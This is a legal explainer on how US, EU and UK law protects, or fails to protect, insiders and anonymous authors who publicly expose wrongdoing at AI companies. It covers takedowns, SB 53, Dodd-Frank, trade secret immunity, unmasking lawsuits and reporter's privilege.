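Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host can avoid liability for users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The user can send a counter-notice, and the host can then restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. But the counter-notice must contain the user's name, address and telephone number, and the host passes it to the complainant. An anonymous author may therefore have to choose between restoring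 the post and staying anonymous. A backup on another service keeps the material available without a counter-notice, at least until the complainant sends a notice there too.

Hosts can also remove posts under their own rules, such as those on personal data, though they don't always side with the complainant. In January 2026 someone complained to Automattic, which hosted Patokallio's blog, that his investigation of Archive.today contained personal data and was defamatory. Patokallio sent a rebuttal, and Automattic left the post up. He wrote under his own name, so replying did not reveal his identity.

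Site owners could once hide pages in the Internet Archive without anyone there reviewing the request. In a statement that ken_b (2018) quoted on a webmasters' forum, the Archive explained that an instruction on a live blog had automatically hidden all of the blog's archived copies. If an author relied on the Archive as a backup, whoever controlled the original site could have hidden it.

An old copy of a post may stay online after the author has changed their mind and corrected it. The Wayback Machine saved DeepDelver's post before Delve replied, so the backup contains neither Delve's defence nor its later apology to customers. DeepDelver could add both to the live post and save a new copy, but the old link would still lead to the old version.

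The same applies to the Delve employee whom DeepDelver accused based on a name in a test document. If DeepDelver withdrew the accusation, the name would remain in the backups. DeepDelver could ask the Internet Archive to exclude the page, but these requests specify addresses and periods of time, so a successful one would probably hide the whole article rather than just the name. Only Archive.today's operator could delete the copies there, and nobody could delete those that readers had downloaded.

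## What does the law protect when the audience is the press or the public?

A company that cannot get every copy of a post deleted can still pursue its author. It can dismiss an insider, sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, or ask a court to make a website hand over the author's details. Most whistleblower laws protect people only if they reported to an employer or a public authority, not if they talked to a newspaper or posted online.

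In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government, so a private company can usually dismiss an employee for talking to a reporter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told the Seattle Post-Intelligencer about problems with the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against the auditors because the Act does not cover disclosures to a newspaper.

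Federal employees have broader protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some flights. MacLean relied on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which does not cover private companies.

The main exception for private employees is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over pay, hours or safety at work. Protected activity can include talking to the press. The Act excludes supervisors, and a warning that a model endangers the public may have too little to do with working conditions to qualify.

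### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects some employees of companies that build the most powerful models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold excludes nearly every startup. At the companies it covers, the law's special protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who discovers a skipped test may not qualify. Contractors do not qualify, because lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

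A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- **The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.** This means a foreseeable risk that one incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control, but it need not have happened yet.
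- **The company has broken the transparency rules in the same law.** For example, a developer with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. That describes the first ground for protection fairly but omits the second. Under the second, an employee could report that a large laboratory had skipped a test promised in its framework, without having to show a catastrophic risk.

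The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, private evaluators such as METR, or the public.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report on the investigation every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Nothing requires the company to tell the public. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that employees send to the state, with identifying details removed. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

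An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. This matters because employers often give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

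Employees not covered by the special protections can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects employees throughout the state who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency or a manager, but it does not list the press among the recipients either.

Congress could override SB 53, which does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years.

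### Trade secrets

A company can sue over a leaked trade secret even if the information is accurate. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created an immunity for whistleblowers, now in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. It protects anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot read.

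An insider can therefore show a confidential report to a lawyer and ask whether to take it to the authorities. But the immunity does not cover giving the same report to a journalist, even one who promises never to print it, or posting it online. It also does not cover warning about something dangerous but legal, or breaking into a computer system to obtain the evidence.

Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer that leaves it out can still sue a person it failed to notify, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person under the federal act.

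### Investor fraud at private companies

The SEC's main whistleblower protections apply to private startups as well as listed companies. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an employer that retaliates against someone for reporting a suspected securities violation to the SEC may have to give the person their job back and pay double the lost wages.

Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they tell the SEC first. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover an employee who had complained only inside the company. SEC rules now require a written report to the agency before the retaliation happens. Dodd-Frank therefore does not protect an employee who tells only a newspaper. An employee who tells the SEC and then a newspaper is protected for the first disclosure, but the company may argue that it dismissed them for the second.

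SEC Rule 21F-17 also prohibits companies from obstructing reports to the agency's staff. An agreement that does so violates the rule even if the company never enforces it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. It has also used the rule against private companies, including Monolith Resources, an energy company it fined $225,000 in 2023 over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so a company can still forbid staff to give confidential files to reporters.

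### Bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour issues. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse.

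The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights or force a retaliation claim into private arbitration.

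The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority inside the company, but not to the press. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend extending the bill to cover public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They also want Congress to remove the wording about a company's failure to respond appropriately, because a company could point to a token response and claim the employee had no protection.

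Another proposal might help people at startups, most of which fall under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill on 9 October that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction.

### Public disclosure in Europe

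The European Union protects some people who go public. Article 15 of Directive 2019/1937, its whistleblower law, covers them in any of three situations:

- They first reported to an authority, whether or not they also reported inside the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
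- They have reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to it would risk retaliation. Evidence might disappear, for example, or the authority might be colluding with the company.

The person must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a field the directive covers. Article 6 also protects people who published anonymously if they are later identified and suffer retaliation. The directive shields them from liability for disclosing trade secrets if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

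The AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. Before then, an insider had to connect the problem to another field the directive covered, such as product safety or personal data. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, so an employee who reveals that a company skipped this testing may now qualify for protection.

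An insider can use the AI Office's reporting tool to take the first step. The directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same conditions as reports to national authorities. It is less clear whether a report through the tool starts the three-month period, because the directive sets that deadline for national authorities. Member states apply the directive through their own statutes, which differ in detail. The directive may also be of little help to someone whose employer and workplace are in California.

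The deadline for countries to put the directive into law was December 2021, after the UK had left the EU. Transformer reports that many of the directive's protections still apply in the UK because it took effect before Brexit, but British workers rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which can protect disclosures to the press. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have behaved reasonably in the circumstances. Usually they must also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The act covers dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken the law. Someone at Google DeepMind in London may therefore have more protection when talking to a reporter than a colleague in California.

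### How a company seeks an author's name

An anonymous author can hope that the company never learns whom to sue. In the United States, however, the company can sue an unknown defendant, usually called John Doe, and use the lawsuit to find out the name:

1. The company files a claim, for example for defamation, breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.
2. It sends the host, such as Substack, a subpoena for the author's name, email address, IP addresses and payment details. In federal court it normally needs a judge's permission to do this so early.
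3. The host usually warns the author, who can hire a lawyer and ask the court, still under a pseudonym, to block the subpoena.
4. If the host has only an email or IP address, the company sends another subpoena to the email or internet provider.

Courts recognise a right to speak anonymously, so many require the company to produce some evidence before they enforce the subpoena. Three state court decisions set out the best-known tests.

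| Case | What the author had posted | What the person or company suing must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Dendrite v. Doe*** (New Jersey, 2001) | Claims on a Yahoo message board about how a software company recorded its revenue | Try to notify the author, identify the exact statements and give evidence for every part of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to anonymity | The author stayed anonymous because the company had not shown that the posts harmed it |
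| ***Doe v. Cahill*** (Delaware, 2005) | Blog comments about a town councillor's character and mental state | Try to notify the author and give enough evidence to justify a trial, except on points that depend on knowing who the author is | The author stayed anonymous because readers would have taken the comments as opinion |
| ***Krinsky v. Doe 6*** (California, 2008) | Crude insults about a drug-testing company's president on a Yahoo message board | Try to notify the author and give basic evidence for every part of the claim, with no separate weighing of interests | The author stayed anonymous because the insults did not state facts |

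Specific accusations are riskier than insults. In *ZL Technologies v. Does* (2017), a California appeals court let a software company pursue the names of people who had reviewed it on the employer-review site Glassdoor, because some reviews made factual claims and the company had offered enough evidence that those claims were false.

Under these tests, a company like Delve that sued for defamation would have to offer evidence that its audits were real before it could learn who had called them fake. If it had that evidence, it could publish it without suing.

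But publishing documents makes it easier for a company to sue over a confidentiality agreement or a trade secret. The company does not have to prove that anything in the post is false, though it still needs evidence that the author disclosed something confidential. In 2017 a California court refused to let Machine Zone, a games company, unmask a Glassdoor reviewer because it had not provided any such evidence. Posting whole internal files lets readers test an accusation, but it also supplies much of that evidence and so makes it easier for the company to find out who leaked them.

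A copyright owner may be able to identify an anonymous poster more quickly by asking a court clerk for a subpoena to the host, which doesn't require suing anyone first. Judges can still refuse to enforce the subpoena, as one in San Francisco did in 2022 to protect an anonymous Twitter user.

Prosecutors face a lower barrier to identifying anonymous writers. In 2017 a federal appeals court ordered Glassdoor to identify anonymous reviewers to a grand jury that was investigating their employer, a government contractor. The prosecutors wanted the reviewers as witnesses and did not suspect them of a crime. The court declined to apply a demanding test because nobody had shown that the investigation was in bad faith. This gives a company another reason to report a leak to the police as theft.

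### Reporter's privilege

Reporter's privilege is a journalist's right to refuse to name a confidential source or hand over unpublished notes. It belongs to the journalist, so it does not stop an employer from identifying the source through its own records and then dismissing that person.

Reporters' legal protection against having to name a source varies from court to court. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury. Many federal courts recognise a limited privilege in civil cases, but a court can override it when someone needs the source's name to pursue a serious claim. In 2024 a federal judge held the journalist Catherine Herridge in contempt for refusing to name a source in a civil lawsuit, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2025. In April 2025 the Justice Department also withdrew rules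 that had sharply limited when prosecutors could demand reporters' records.

Nearly every state offers journalists some protection against having to reveal a source. California's is strong. A court there cannot hold a journalist in contempt for refusing to reveal a source or unpublished information, although a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can override this. A company may therefore prefer to sue in federal court, where state law does not always apply.

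A newsletter author can probably claim the privilege in California. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to know who had leaked plans for an unreleased product to two news websites. The court held that the law covered the sites because they regularly gathered and published news, and it barred Apple from getting the emails from a provider. In 2011, New Jersey's highest court refused to protect a woman who had posted on a message board, because it did not consider the board similar to a news outlet. A series of researched articles on Substack looks more like the sites in *O'Grady*, but a single post containing an employer's files might not qualify.

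The privilege would also protect only part of what an anonymous author wants to hide. DeepDelver might use it to avoid naming the second source who supplied Delve's internal plans. It would not cover DeepDelver's own name, and whether that stayed secret would depend on tests such as the one in *Krinsky*.

### What companies' own policies offer

A company can promise more than the law requires, but employees can rely on the promise only if they know what it is. On 30 July 2025, more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. They also asked companies to show how well their whistleblowing systems worked. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), OpenAI was then the only frontier company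 that had published its policy.

AIWI's Karl Koch told Transformer that one company, which he declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. In late 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy, and Koch hoped it would commit to releasing figures on how many people used the system and what happened to their reports. OpenAI had made no such commitment.

OpenAI then expanded its policy in January 2026, after what The Information described as similar steps by Anthropic. OpenAI's policy does not protect leaks to the media, which it lists as misconduct. Neither Transformer nor The Information reports that Anthropic protects staff who talk to journalists, and SB 53 does not require it to. The Information also reports that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

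Contracts can restrict people long after they leave a company. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company under her own name. According to Transformer, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. OpenAI's former non-disparagement terms would have similarly restricted departing staff.

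Public commitments may be even harder to enforce. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to a commentary by Koch and two others. Mikita Balesni says he lost the company's trust, and then his job, for talking to outside safety organisations. An employee in that position would find it hard to sue on the basis of a moral commitment.

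### Three people who go public

Maya works at a frontier laboratory in California and tells a reporter that the laboratory skipped a safety test. SB 53 does not protect that conversation, even if her job makes her a covered employee. She would be in a stronger position if she had already told the Attorney General. The laboratory could still dismiss her for talking to the reporter, but if she showed that her report to the Attorney General contributed to the dismissal, the laboratory would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court might also consider whether the dismissal violated public policy, but she could not count on winning. If she described the problem without handing over documents, the laboratory would have less evidence for a trade secret claim, though her confidentiality agreement might also cover the facts she described.

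In the EU, Maya might be able to go to the reporter at once if she reasonably believed the model posed an imminent danger. If the danger was less urgent, she would probably have to report to an authority first and wait. The directive has covered the AI Act only since August 2026, so courts have had little time to decide how imminent a risk from an AI model must be.

Leo, a hypothetical startup employee, anonymously posts revenue records that contradict what the company told investors. Dodd-Frank would have protected him from retaliation if he had sent the records to the SEC, which could have received them in confidence, but it does not protect the post. The startup could sue him as an unknown defendant and could probably show easily that the records were confidential. Leo could argue that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding fraud, but courts have not settled the limits of that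 argument, and the records may also contain customers' names and prices unrelated to the fraud. If he had posted only his conclusion, the startup would have had to offer evidence that it was false before unmasking him for defamation, but readers would have had little reason to believe him.

**Nina works for a customer of an AI startup and publishes the startup's files.** She doesn't work for the startup, so most laws against retaliation do not help her, although her own employer might dismiss her for involving it in a dispute. She can report suspected investor fraud to the SEC, which also rewards outsiders. The trade secret immunity covers her if she shows the files in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The EU directive might protect her because it covers breaches at an organisation that a person dealt with through their work.

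Nina's legal risk depends heavily on how she got the files. If the startup had left them on a public page, it would struggle to show that she broke into anything, though downloading and republishing them might still breach her employer's contract. If she guessed a web address to open a tool that her employer had not paid for, as DeepDelver described doing, it is less certain whether she broke the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. It did not decide whether a contract can limit that access or whether only a technical barrier can, and California's own computer crime law may be stricter. The startup's other customers might also sue Nina for publishing their private data, even if everything she wrote about the startup was true.
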